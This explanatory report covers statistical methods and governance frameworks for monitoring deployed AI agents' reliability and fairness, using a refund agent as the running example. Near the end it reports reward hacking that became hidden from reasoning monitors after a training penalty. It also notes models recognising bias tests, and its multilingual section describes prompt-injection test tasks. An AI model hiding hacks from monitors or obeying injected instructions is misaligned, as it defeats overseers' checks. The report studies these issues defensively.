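The gap is therefore 2 points, plus or minus 2.7. The agent's error rate for customers who write in dialect could be anywhere from 0.7 points lower than for the others to 4.7 points higher, so the shop can't conclude that the agent treats them worse or that it treats them equally. If the true gap is 2 points, the shop would need about four months of data to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

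About 98% of the uncertainty in the difference between the groups' error rates comes from the smaller group's 300 runs, so more data on the larger group would hardly help. The smaller group's sample size matters most when people have to check the results. If staff can check 600 runs a month, a random sample would include about 18 from the smaller group, and the margin of error for the difference would be about 11 points. If they instead checked all 300 of the smaller group's runs and 300 from the larger group, the margin would be 3.5 points.

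Splitting customers into finer groups makes the problem worse, but combining them can hide a real effect. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) examined how a content-selection algorithm responded to demographic signals. Average effects were near zero because the algorithm responded in opposite directions for different types of user. Of 252 effects, 26 were statistically significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce about 13. Some of the 26 were probably real, but the significance tests alone could not show which.

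### Case mix

Error rates may also differ because groups send different kinds of request, even if the agent handles the same request equally well for every group. Suppose the agent gets 2% of routine requests and 10% of difficult ones wrong, whoever sends them. If 10% of older customers' requests are difficult and 40% of younger customers' are, the error rate is 2.8% for older customers and 5.2% for younger ones.

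Case mix can also hide a gap:

| | Errors on routine requests | Errors on difficult requests | Share of requests that are difficult | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older customers | 2% | 10% | 25% | 4.0% |
| Younger customers | 3% | 13% | 10% | 4.0% |

The agent does worse for younger customers on both types of request, but they send fewer difficult ones. To remove the effect of this difference, the shop can apply each group's error rates to the same mix of requests. If 20% of requests were difficult in both groups, the overall error rate would be 5.0% for younger customers and 3.6% for the other group.

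Researchers can mistake differences between job applications for bias against a group of applicants. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) had models rate applications under different names. When they reworded the instructions, applicants with names common among Black Americans appeared to lose 0.32 points on a five-point scale. But the two groups of names had been attached to different applications. When both groups of names were used on the same applications, the effect was only 0.01 points.

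However, adjusting for difficulty can hide unfairness. For example, an agent may misunderstand a customer's dialect, which makes the conversation longer. If the shop then labels the request as difficult because of the conversation's length, the adjustment removes part of that unfairness from the measurement. The shop should sort requests by facts that existed before the run, such as the price or the number of items.

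### When nobody records the group

Most customers have no reason to tell a lamp shop their race or first language. The shop can ask a sample of them in a voluntary survey, although people who had a bad experience may respond at a different rate from others. If the shop wants to compare groups by something recorded in the trace, such as the language of the message, it can use the trace instead.

Guessing the group from a name or address is riskier. If 20% of the people in each guessed group belong to the other, a true gap of 4 points in error rates is measured as 2.4, even if the wrong guesses are unrelated to the agent's errors. A small measured gap may therefore only reflect poor guesses. A paired test avoids this problem because the tester decides which group each invented customer appears to belong to.

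### How the agent treats people during a run

Equal outcomes can hide unequal treatment. The agent might pay the right refund to 96% of customers in two groups, but ask 10% of one group for a photograph and 40% of the other. The shop can look for such differences by comparing a few measures of the path between groups:

| Measure | What a gap may mean |
|---|---|
| Questions or requests for evidence per run | The agent demands more proof from one group |
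| Escalation rate | One group has to wait for a person more often, or gets help from one more easily |
| Timeout rate | One group gets no answer more often |
| Time from the first message to the result | One group has to spend more effort to get the same refund |

Timeouts can also distort the comparison of error rates if only finished runs are counted. Suppose 4% of finished runs are wrong in each group, but 3% of the first group's runs time out and 10% of the second's do. The agent then fails 6.9% of requests from the first group and 13.6% from the second.

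Escalations need more interpretation. CHAI separates those that a policy requires, those where the agent rightly hands over a risky or uncertain case, and those where a person has to rescue a task the agent should have managed, and it counts only the last kind as failures by the agent. If older customers reach a person more often because their orders are more often above $200, the shop's approval rule explains the gap.

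*AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models request more evidence about some people than others. Before deciding on a job application, the model could request one more piece of information. The main model did so in 8% to 17% of hiring calls, depending on the applicant's group. There were six groups with 60 calls each, and chance could explain the differences. The model never received the information, so the test measured how often it made requests, not how much extra work they would create for a real applicant.

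### Paired tests and their noise floor

A paired test sends the agent two versions of a request that differ in one detail, such as a name, a dialect or a language. The underlying request is the same, so a difference in the results can't be due to groups sending different kinds of requests. Researchers used the method with fictitious job applications long before language models existed.

Non-determinism spoils a single pair. Suppose the agent approves a certain borderline refund in 80% of runs, whatever the customer's name. If the shop sends it once under each of two names, the probability that the outcomes differ is

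2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32

Two identical requests would also end differently 32% of the time, even with no bias. This is the test's noise floor, so a single pair with different outcomes doesn't prove bias. A pair with matching outcomes doesn't rule it out either, because an agent that favours one name will still often approve both.

The shop can fix this by running each version many times and comparing the approval rates. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 70%, it needs about 290 runs of each version, or about 1,100 to detect a fall from 80% to 75%. It should spread these runs over many different requests, since any single request may be unusual.

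With many pairs, the direction of the differences is more informative than their number. Suppose the agent approves 84% of requests under one name and 76% under the other. About 32% of pairs then end differently, the same share as if it approved 80% under both names. But in 1,000 pairs, about 202 of the differences favour the first name and 122 favour the second. Noise alone would split them roughly in half. McNemar's test gives a value of about 20, well above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level.

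Comparing more than two groups increases the differences that arise from noise alone. If the shop sends the same borderline refund under six names, at least one outcome will differ from the others in 74% of cases (1 − 0.8⁶ − 0.2⁶), even if the agent ignores names. Noise has a similar effect on numerical scores. Morla and colleagues prove that, when the noise is normally distributed, the average range of six scores is 2.25 times the average difference between two. An earlier draft of their paper compared the range across six groups with the difference between two repeats, found a ratio of about 2.4 and reported it as substantial bias, but nearly all of it came from comparing six scores with two. They now compare the range across six groups with the range expected from six random draws of the noise between repeated calls.

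A swap may change more than the tester intends. Morla and colleagues found that names which signal race also signal social class, so a name test measures the response to both. Translation is harder, because an agent reads its tools and data as well as the customer's message. *SEATauBench* (2026), a customer-service test in English and five other languages, changes the language of the conversation and of the tools separately, which helps to locate the cause of a gap. According to *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese customer-service test, machine translation makes conversations unnatural, so a poor result in another language may come from the translation.

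Many testers save money by having a language model play the customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users varied less than the people, cooperated more, and gave more information at the start. A test that uses simulated dialect speakers could therefore miss the misunderstandings it is meant to find.

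### Stable decisions for one group, arbitrary ones for another

Suppose 80% of requests are valid among both older and younger customers. The agent approves every valid request from older customers and refuses every invalid one. For younger customers, it ignores the evidence and approves each request with 80% probability. Both groups have an approval rate of 80%, but the agent makes no errors for older customers and gets 32% of younger customers' requests wrong.

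Error rates by group would reveal this, but in live use the shop often doesn't know the right answers. It can still rerun a sample of requests from each group in a safe copy of its systems. Two runs of the same request would always agree for older customers but would disagree 32% of the time for younger ones.

Research on fairness in machine learning has a measure for this. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, studied programs that sort people into two classes. They trained 101 versions of a program on different samples of the same data and calculated how often two versions agreed about the same person. They call this self-consistency. Applied to an agent's repeated runs of one request, the formula is

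self-consistency = 1 − 2 × approvals × refusals / (runs × (runs − 1))

If the agent approves a request in eight of ten runs, its self-consistency is 1 − 2 × 8 × 2 / (10 × 9), or 0.64. A decision that never changes scores 1, and one made by coin toss scores about 0.5. Unlike the run consistency score described earlier, this score compares decisions with each other rather than with the right answer, so the shop can use it on unlabelled live requests.

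On COMPAS, a dataset about whether defendants reoffend, Cooper and colleagues found that self-consistency was below 0.7 for about half the people and close to 0.5 for nearly a quarter. Yet racial groups had similar average error rates and similar levels of arbitrariness. On Old Adult, a common fairness benchmark, decisions about men were more arbitrary than decisions about women. Group error rates therefore don't show how many individual decisions are arbitrary, or whether one group gets more of them.

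These programs' decisions vary with the data they learned from, whereas an agent's decisions can vary each time it runs. The comparison is still useful because the person affected gets only one decision in either case and can't see that different training data or another run would have reversed it.

*Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2023) found that corrections that narrow the gap in error rates between groups can make individual decisions more arbitrary, even while accuracy and fairness metrics still look good. If the shop changes its agent's instructions to close a gap, it should then rerun requests from each group as well as compare the groups' error rates.

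### Audits of full agents

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested a multi-step agent with real people. The agent, built on GPT-4o, handled returns and order changes for a simulated shop. Each participant tried four of 18 tasks. The American participants were White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, in three age groups.

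The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and in 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The gap remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, but that group included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English. Differences between young participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria were smaller and could have been due to chance.

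The gap seems to have arisen when the agent took the right kind of action but got a detail wrong, such as the item. This happened in 39.0% of tasks for speakers of African American Vernacular English and 25.2% for the others. The agent left out required information or gave wrong information at about the same rate for both groups.

Participants wrote their own messages, so the test was not paired, and dialect and race were correlated in the sample. The study therefore can't separate the effect of wording from other differences between participants. When the researchers read 45 failed conversations, they attributed 62% of the failures to the user and 24% to the agent. User errors don't excuse the gap, since an agent for the public has to handle vague and incomplete messages. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer agents may do better.

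Testing the agent with simulated customers would have given a misleading forecast of its success with real ones. The two success rates differed by an average of 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

*Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) examined shopping agents that looked up a user's profile or read their email, then recommended flights, health insurance or doctoral programmes. The agents used tools over several steps but did not buy anything. The researchers ran 325,000 experiments on 13 models with 32 invented users. The users were all named Alex, made identical requests and had the same 200 options.

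Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to wealthier users. The gap was largest for Claude Opus 4.8, at $198 for flights and $284 a month for insurance. Compared with recommendations made without personal information, the flights recommended to wealthy users cost $85 more on average, and those recommended to poor users cost $51 less.

A wealthy traveller may well prefer a better seat, and Priyanshu and colleagues accept that the gap alone doesn't show harm. But some agents took wealth into account even when the user asked for the cheapest option, which is much harder to defend.

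Hiding information from the agents reduced the gaps between groups only when the right details were hidden. Hiding financial details cut the gaps on flights from $92–$198 to $17 or less. Hiding employment details raised GPT-5.5's gap on insurance from $122 to $171 a month, because the model relied more on the financial details that remained. A company therefore can't assume that removing one field from customer records will make its agent treat groups equally.

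### Audits of single decisions

Most tests of bias in hiring, lending and health care still examine one answer at a time. Morla and colleagues had four models make 7,909 decisions about job applications, loans and the urgency of medical cases, using names that signalled six combinations of race and gender. Each decision was a single call to a model. Some prompts asked the model to reason or to imagine a panel debate, but the models used no tools.

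Of 34 combinations of model, subject and prompt, four showed a statistically significant difference between groups, all in hiring. In each, names that signalled white men scored lowest, by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. In one combination, the model advanced 50% of applications under those names and 65% under names that signalled Black women. The ratio is 0.77, below the four-fifths (0.80) that US regulators use as a warning sign in hiring. However, this was one result among 34 and came from only 24 invented applicants, and the four-fifths rule does not account for chance.

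Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests about the same three subjects to five models, again with one call per decision. After correcting for the number of tests, they found no statistically significant difference in any of their 36 planned comparisons between groups. They could rule out a penalty as large as the one an earlier study reported when the models ranked job applicants, but their estimates for lending and medical cases were too imprecise to rule one out.

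The order of the candidates mattered about as much as their names. When the models ranked four candidates, the one listed first gained 0.11 places on average. The models also seemed to recognise obvious tests. Researchers showed a model an earlier request to rank four identical applications under different names, and asked what the request was for. It described a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. The model had ranked all the identical applications equally, so these comparisons could not reveal a preference. The researchers had to vary the quality of the applications to hide the test.

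The small effects in these audits don't contradict the 11-point gap for dialect speakers. A name is one detail in a structured application, while a dialect affects every message in a conversation. An agent that misreads one message may then use wrong information in a later tool call. However, the studies used different models, tasks and groups, so they can't establish that running a model as an agent increases bias. To test that, researchers would have to give the same model the same cases both as single questions and as full tasks.

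### The joint test in nine languages

In a project led by Singapore, government AI institutes from several countries tested two agents on 156 tasks in English and in translations into eight other languages (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*). Model A was a large closed model and Model B a smaller open one. Both used simulated tools over several steps.

In 93 of the tasks, the user asked for something harmful, such as a phishing email. In 38, a harmless request led the agent to a file or web page with hidden malicious instructions. The other 25 were harmless but easy to handle unsafely. People judged every run, and an agent passed if it refused the harmful requests, ignored the hidden instructions, and completed the harmless tasks safely or asked for clarification.

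| Language | Model A passed | Model B passed |
|---|---|---|
| English | 57% | 24% |
| Japanese | about 52% | about 25% |
| French | 51% | 35% |
| Kiswahili | 51% | 20% |
| Hindi | 48% | 26% |
| Farsi | 47% | 21% |
| Korean | 40% | 20% |
| Mandarin Chinese | about 39% | about 27% |
| Telugu | about 33% | about 14% |

The Japanese and Mandarin figures combine the rates reported for each type of task, and the Telugu figures are derived from the reported drop relative to English. The national teams' figures don't always agree. For example, Model A's English pass rate is 57% in one chapter and 60% in another.

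Each agent attempted each task only once per language, so small differences could be due to chance. With 156 tasks, a pass rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 8 points. Model A's 24-point drop in Telugu is too large to be chance, but its 6-point drop in French could be. Model B did best in French, not English.

The Korean team compared results on individual tasks in English and Korean. In 50 cases the agent passed in English and failed in Korean, and in nine it did the reverse. Random variation between runs would produce about equal numbers of each, so it can't explain this difference. Translation errors or differences between the people who judged the runs could still explain it.

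A low pass rate also has more than one cause. In Telugu, Model A failed for technical reasons in about 14% of tasks that involved sensitive information, compared with 1.3% in English. Some of the safe results in Farsi came from the agents' lack of skill. They often started a harmful task but couldn't make the tools work, and in some tests they seemed less able to follow the malicious instructions hidden in a file. The Farsi team expects agents to become less safe in that language as they become more capable in it.

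Two other models also graded the runs. One model's grades differed from people's on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other's on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The two models usually graded more leniently than people did, but both graded more strictly in Mandarin.

A grader whose errors vary by language can exaggerate a gap between groups. On harmful requests, people passed one agent 33% of the time in English and 27% in Japanese, a gap of 6 points. A model grader passed the same agent 53% of the time in English and 33% in Japanese, a gap of about 19 points. Correcting for grader errors with one set of error rates for both languages would not fix this, so people would have to label a sample of runs in each language.

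## Thresholds and changes over time in a live system

Suppose the refund agent gets 5% of requests wrong one week and 6.5% the next. The shop has to decide whether to investigate, and it will decide more fairly if it sets the rule before seeing the numbers. It needs a baseline (the error rate it expects, based on a period when the agent ran normally) and a threshold (how far the rate can move from the baseline before it triggers an alarm). It also needs a sampling plan, which specifies how many runs people check each week and how they choose them, and a plan for responding to alarms.

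### A control chart

Factories have used control charts since the 1920s to tell ordinary variation from a real change in a process. The shop plots the error rate each week and draws limits three standard errors either side of the baseline. If the baseline is 5% and staff check 1,000 runs a week, then

limits = 0.05 ± 3 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000) = 0.05 ± 0.021

or 2.9% and 7.1%. The week at 6.5% is within the limits, so the shop waits. As long as the true rate stays at 5%, chance alone will push a week outside the limits about 0.27% of the time, or once in seven years. A week below 2.9% also deserves a look, because the agent may have improved or the people checking it may have become careless.

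The limits detect changes in the error rate but don't show whether a 5% rate is acceptable. An agent that steadily gets one refund in 20 wrong will stay inside them for years. If the shop can't accept an error rate above 3%, it needs a separate fixed maximum.

A control chart is also slow to detect small changes. If the true error rate rises to 7%, the chart has a 47% chance of detecting it each week, so the shop will find out after about two weeks on average. A rise to 6% takes about 12 weeks to detect, by which time the agent has made roughly 280 extra errors. A cumulative sum chart is quicker because it adds up the evidence from successive weeks. Each week, the shop subtracts 5.35 percentage points from the error rate and adds the result to a running total, which it resets to zero whenever the total turns negative. The chart raises an alarm when the total passes 3.4 percentage points.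 It detects a rise to 6% in about six weeks, with about as few false alarms as the control chart.

### Runs that go wrong together

Both charts assume that the results of different runs are independent. In practice, a sale may bring 20 requests about the same lamp, and an agent that misreads the price once will probably misread it again. Suppose the week's runs come in groups of 20 and the correlation between any two results in a group is 0.1. If one run in a group is wrong, each of the others has a 14.5% chance of being wrong instead of 5%.

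For groups of m runs with correlation ρ, the variance of the weekly error rate grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

which here is 1 + 19 × 0.1, or 2.9. The limits widen by the square root of that, about 1.7.

| | Independent runs | Groups of 20, correlation 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower limit | 2.9% | 1.5% |
| Upper limit | 7.1% | 8.5% |
| Average wait to detect a rise to 7% | About 2 weeks | About 8 weeks |

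The 1,000 grouped runs contain about as much information as 345 independent ones. If the shop overlooked the grouping and kept the narrow limits, it would get a false alarm in about 8% of weeks, or four a year from a single metric.

The shop can check whether its runs are correlated by looking at past weeks when nothing changed. If the runs were independent, the weekly rate would vary with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, so a standard deviation of 1.2 would suggest that runs are correlated within groups like these. Staff could get the narrow limits back by checking one run from each of 1,000 groups, if the shop has that many. One participant in the workshops behind Rao and colleagues' report for NIST called measuring uncertainty in monitoring "extremely important and underappreciated".

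### Forty metrics at once

A false alarm every seven years is easy to live with, but few companies watch only one number. Five metrics for each of eight customer groups already make 40. If the 40 are independent, the chance that at least one of them crosses its limits in a given week is

1 − (1 − 0.0027)^40 = 0.10

The shop would therefore investigate about six false alarms a year even if nothing changed. Widening the limits to four standard errors would bring the total back to about one every seven years, but detecting a rise from 5% to 7% would then take about six weeks instead of two.

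When a metric crosses its limit, it is usually better for staff to check another 1,000 runs before anyone changes the agent. Two samples in a row will rarely cross the same limit by chance, and the extra check is needed only a few times a year.

Real metrics are seldom independent. If the order system slows down, timeouts, retries, run times and costs all rise together, and the shop gets four alarms about one fault. Alarms therefore come in clusters, and staff should look for a common cause before investigating each one separately.

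### What happens after an alarm

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), suggests matching the response to the risk. Staff can review low-priority alerts at a scheduled time. A high-priority alert may require the company to halt the agent until a person has reviewed the alert, and a catastrophic malfunction may require shutting the agent down and switching to a fallback. IMDA's examples of triggers include an attempt at unauthorised access and too many repeated tool calls within a set time, though it leaves companies to set the limit on repeated calls.

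A control chart works poorly for unauthorised access, because an event that happens once in 10,000 runs will be missing from nearly every weekly sample. The shop should treat even a single refund to the wrong customer as an alarm. It should also decide in advance who can switch off the payment tool at night. Participants in NIST's workshops said that companies often have no clear plan for handling the anomalies they find.

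### Four causes of a shift

Once a second sample confirms a rise, the shop needs to know whether the model or scaffold changed, the tools or data changed, or customers started sending different requests. If the second sample looks normal, the rise was most likely due to chance.

Fixed test requests help separate these causes. The shop chooses, say, 200 past requests with known answers and has the agent rerun them every week in two ways. The first run uses a frozen copy of the shop's systems, where every lookup returns the same data each week. The second uses the current order system, with the payment and email tools disconnected.

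| Cause | Example | Fixed requests, frozen systems | Fixed requests, current systems | Live error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed model or scaffold | The provider updates the model | Worse | Worse | Worse |
| Changed tools or data | The order system moves the voucher to a new field | Same | Worse | Worse |
| Changed users or tasks | A sale brings more orders with vouchers | Same | Same | Worse |
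| Chance | An unlucky sample | Same | Same | Worse, then back to normal |

Repeating the same requests also makes small changes easier to see, because their difficulty stays constant. For example, the shop might run 200 requests five times each every week. With the variances that Sediqin and colleagues measured for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the difference between two weeks' scores would have a standard error of 3.9 percentage points if the shop drew new requests each week, but only 0.9 points if it reused the same ones.

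The table works only if the fixed set contains the kind of request that went wrong. Suppose a model update harms only refunds with two vouchers, and none of the 200 requests has two. Both versions of the test will look normal, and the shop will wrongly attribute the errors to a change in the mix of customer requests. It can check that explanation by comparing error rates over time within each type of request, because a change in the mix alone would not alter them.

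A fixed set of test requests also goes out of date as products and customers change. The shop can replace a few requests at a time and run the old and new ones together for several weeks, so that it doesn't mistake a harder test for a worse agent. Participants told Rao and colleagues that they struggled to keep up with vendors' rapid releases. A company that changes its model and its tools on the same day will also have trouble telling the effects apart.

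### Memory as a cause of drift

An agent with stored memory can get worse even if the model, scaffold, tools and customers stay the same, because notes from earlier runs affect later ones. If the refund agent writes "customer always pays list price" on the lamp customer's record, it may refund her too much again next year.

Such errors build up slowly. Suppose the agent adds a wrong note to 0.5% of customer records each week and nobody removes any. After ten weeks, about 5% of records contain one. If a wrong note leads to an error half the time, the overall error rate rises from 5% to about 7.2%, or roughly 0.2 percentage points a week.

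If errors rise gradually, a shop that compares each week with the one before will never see a jump. A baseline recalculated from the previous four weeks has the same weakness, because it rises along with the errors and stays only about half a point behind them. The shop should therefore keep the baseline fixed until there is a reason to change it, such as a new version of the agent that has passed its tests.

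Fixed test requests will miss the problem if they start with an empty memory. The shop can run them once with an empty memory and once with a copy of the current notes, and the gap between the scores measures how much the notes help or hurt. If the notes lower the scores, it can rerun the test with copies from earlier dates to find when the trouble began. The test runs must not write to the live memory, or they will change the agent.

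Shared notes also cause correlated errors. If every run involving a product receives the same wrong note about that product, those runs will tend to fail together, and the control chart's limits will be too narrow.

### What official frameworks recommend

IMDA published version 1.0 of its framework in January 2026. MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026) reports that version 1.5 followed on 20 May and incorporated feedback from more than 60 companies. Version 1.0 recommended regular audits of human oversight but did not mention override rates. According to a law firm's summary, Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the update recommends monitoring how often people override the agent and how quickly they respond. The aim is to catch automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output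 too readily.

These two measures are easy to collect, but like approval rates, they can't reliably distinguish a better agent from approval fatigue on their own. A control chart of overrides would at least show when something changed, and planted errors could then help explain why.

The update also recommends change management, because a small change to a complex system can have larger effects. The shop would log each change to the prompt, tools or model, and rerun its fixed requests before releasing the change. None of this is compulsory. When a member of parliament asked what would lead the government to turn the framework into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors, the ministry for digital development described the framework as guidance (MDDI, 2026).

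In the United States, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) recommends that organisations document the risks they can't or won't measure and consider other ways to track them. It also warns that a risk isn't necessarily low because it can't be measured. For example, the refund agent's logs don't record how many customers left after a wrongful refusal. The shop could document that gap and phone some of the customers it refused.

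NIST's framework has no thresholds, and NIST wrote it before agents were common. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* criticises it for leaving out an agent's autonomy, actions and operating domain. A bank could follow all of NIST's advice and still not know whether a particular agent is reliable.

NIST returned to monitoring in March 2026 with a report by Rao and colleagues, which draws on three workshops and 87 papers. It mainly records unsolved problems, including how to detect drift and how often to measure. Participants said that they had no standards to monitor against and that it was often unclear what to monitor. They also said that different uses need different metrics, which makes it hard to build common tools. The report doesn't recommend an error rate or alarm limit for agents.

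US regulators expect banks to manage the risk that their models are wrong, but the guidance on this risk that federal banking agencies issued in April 2026 (SR 26-2) does not cover generative or agentic AI. Instead, it refers banks to their broader risk management. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* acknowledges that this gives banks more flexibility, but argues that it leaves them without clear expectations from their supervisors.

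### The Agent Reliability Profile

The Profile is a proposal to fill that gap. MLCommons, a non-profit organisation that develops AI benchmarks, led the work, and the draft circulated for comment in September 2026. Mike Hsu, a former acting head of the US agency that supervises national banks, is a contributor.

A Profile is a claim that a specific agent works reliably within a stated operating boundary, which has four parts. The draft covers finance but suggests that other fields could adapt it, so the table applies it to the refund agent.

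| Part of the boundary | What it records | The refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy tier | How much the agent does without a person, from T0 (it only reads or suggests) to T4 (nobody approves its actions as they happen) | T3: it handles whole requests but passes refunds above $200 to staff |
| Operational design domain | The use, data, customers and jurisdiction | Refunds for the shop's own customers in one country |
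| Action classes | What the agent may and may not do | It may look up orders, issue refunds and send email. It may not open other customers' orders or change permissions |
| Control envelope | The limits and checks around the agent | The $200 rule, lookups for the current customer only, and a full log |

Each part leads to a test that the agent can fail. A tester could ask the agent about tax, which is outside its domain, and see whether it stops. The tester could also check whether the lookup limit exists in the running software or only in a policy document.

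Evidence about how people use the agent can override its settings when the draft assigns a tier. At tier T2, a person approves every important action. If the logs show that reviewers approve by reflex, the draft would classify the agent as T3, even if the software requires approval. The draft doesn't yet give numbers for this rule, and it lists how to recognise careful review from approval patterns as an open research question.

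The Profile's floors, which are pass-or-fail conditions, depend on what the agent does. In one of the draft's examples, an agent that reviews alerts about possible financial crime must not invent facts in its reports or attempt a regulatory filing, and it must recognise cases outside its domain often enough to meet a set threshold. Testers can miss a rare breach, so passing a floor means only that they found no failure under the conditions they tried.

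A Profile also expires. In the draft's two worked examples, it lasts one month or until a material change, whichever comes first. An invalidation list names the changes that would normally end it early:

- use in a new domain
- permission for a more consequential type of action
- removal of a critical control
- new ways for agents to delegate work to each other
- a change of model or scaffold that could alter the behaviour that testers measured.

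If a bank builds many agents on one shared platform, a material change to the platform can end all the agents' Profiles at once. This is inconvenient but reflects the risk, since a fault in the platform could affect every agent on it.

A listed change can trigger a retest only if somebody knows about it. If a provider alters a model without changing its name, the Profile will look valid until it expires, unless the bank's fixed test requests reveal the difference. The draft's minimum description of a deployment lists the model, scaffold, tools, credentials and environment, but not stored memory. An agent could therefore keep its Profile for up to a month after errors enter its memory.

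Frequent changes could create the opposite problem of constant retesting. A team that edits its agent's instructions every day can't wait for a full evaluation each time. The draft allows partial retests but doesn't specify which changes need which kind of retest.

Profiles also differ in their level of evidence. At level 1, a bank compiles the Profile from its own documents and settings without running the agent. At level 2, the bank tests the agent, and at level 3, an independent assessor does. Each of the four parts of the boundary gets its own level, and the headline level is the lowest of the four. Two agents with identical floors may therefore have very different evidence for those floors.

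The proposal is untested. The first planned steps are to check whether two institutions describe the same agent in the same words, and whether banks can produce Profiles at a reasonable cost. Nobody has shown that agents with a Profile cause fewer incidents. The proposal also leaves fairness to other frameworks, so an agent could meet every floor and still make far more errors for one group of customers than for another.

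### Whether to combine the metrics into one score

The Profile reports its metrics separately and has no overall performance score, though there is a reasonable case for one. A manager choosing among 30 products can't compare 40 metrics for each, and a board with hundreds of agents needs to know which to discuss first. People who receive only separate metrics will weigh them in their heads anyway, perhaps differently each time. A published formula at least lets others see the weights and argue about them.

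MLCommons sees a need for simpler summaries. Its Agentic Product Maturity Ladder is meant to help people decide whether to adopt a product. It groups test results under broad questions, such as whether an agent can do a task and whether it stays within the tasks it supports.

The main objection to a single score is that a gain in one area can hide a loss in another. *SwarmScore-Canary* (Stone, 2026), an individual's proposal for an internet standard, gives an agent up to 300 points for technical execution and up to 100 for safety. If these points are added together, an agent that gains 100 points for technical execution can lose all 100 of its safety points and keep the same total. Different weights would change how many technical points it takes to offset a lost safety point, but any sum of points allows some offsetting.

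The manager could reject every product that fails a floor, then rank the rest by score. This avoids the worst trade-offs and seems a fair compromise for choosing a product, provided that the separate results stay visible.

A combined score is less useful as an alarm, because it may not change if errors rise while timeouts fall. If it does change, staff still have to look at the separate metrics to find out why.

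### When a metric becomes a target

Goodhart's law applies to all of these metrics, not only to tests of reviewers. Suppose the shop promises its engineers a bonus for getting timeouts below 1%. They could make the agent faster, or tell it to refuse any request it hasn't finished after four minutes. The refusals would meet the target but leave customers worse off.

The same thing can happen without bad intent. Suppose an engineer tries 20 versions of a prompt on 1,000 different requests each, and all 20 have a true error rate of 5%. By chance, the best will show an error rate of about 3.7%. The engineer releases it in good faith, and the next week's error rate goes back to 5%. Anyone who takes 3.7% as the new baseline will get an alarm about a decline in performance that never happened. The engineer can avoid this by testing the winning version again on fresh requests.

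Training can put far more pressure on a metric than a person working for a bonus does. A reward hack is a way for a model to score well in training without properly doing the task. Google has described a case in which a penalty for reward hacks accidentally affected a model's written reasoning, the text it produces before its answer. Engineers often read this text for signs of cheating.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

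Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have reported a large improvement, even though the problem seemed to have grown, judging by the solutions. If the 26% is a fair measure of the hacking rate, the number of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention roughly quadrupled.

Google also looked at a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports the view that the penalty caused the drop. This was one small training run, not part of any production model, so the exact figures may not apply to other models. Google gives the episode in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

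A company that only deploys agents can make a similar mistake. If it rewrites its agent's instructions until the automated grader stops flagging runs, the agent may be breaking fewer rules, or it may be breaking them in ways the grader doesn't detect. To find out which, people need to read a sample of unflagged runs from before and after the change.

Institutions have similar incentives when they describe their own agents. The Profile draft acknowledges that banks and vendors will want favourable classifications, and it proposes to treat any claim without evidence as if the agent had no Profile. For benchmarks that compare institutions, it proposes hidden test scenarios that change regularly.

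The shop can do the same on a smaller scale by hiding 100 of its fixed requests from the engineers and telling them only the total score. If the agent improves on the visible requests but not on the hidden ones, the engineers have probably tuned it to the visible ones. They still learn a little about the hidden requests from each total, so the shop should replace those requests from time to time.
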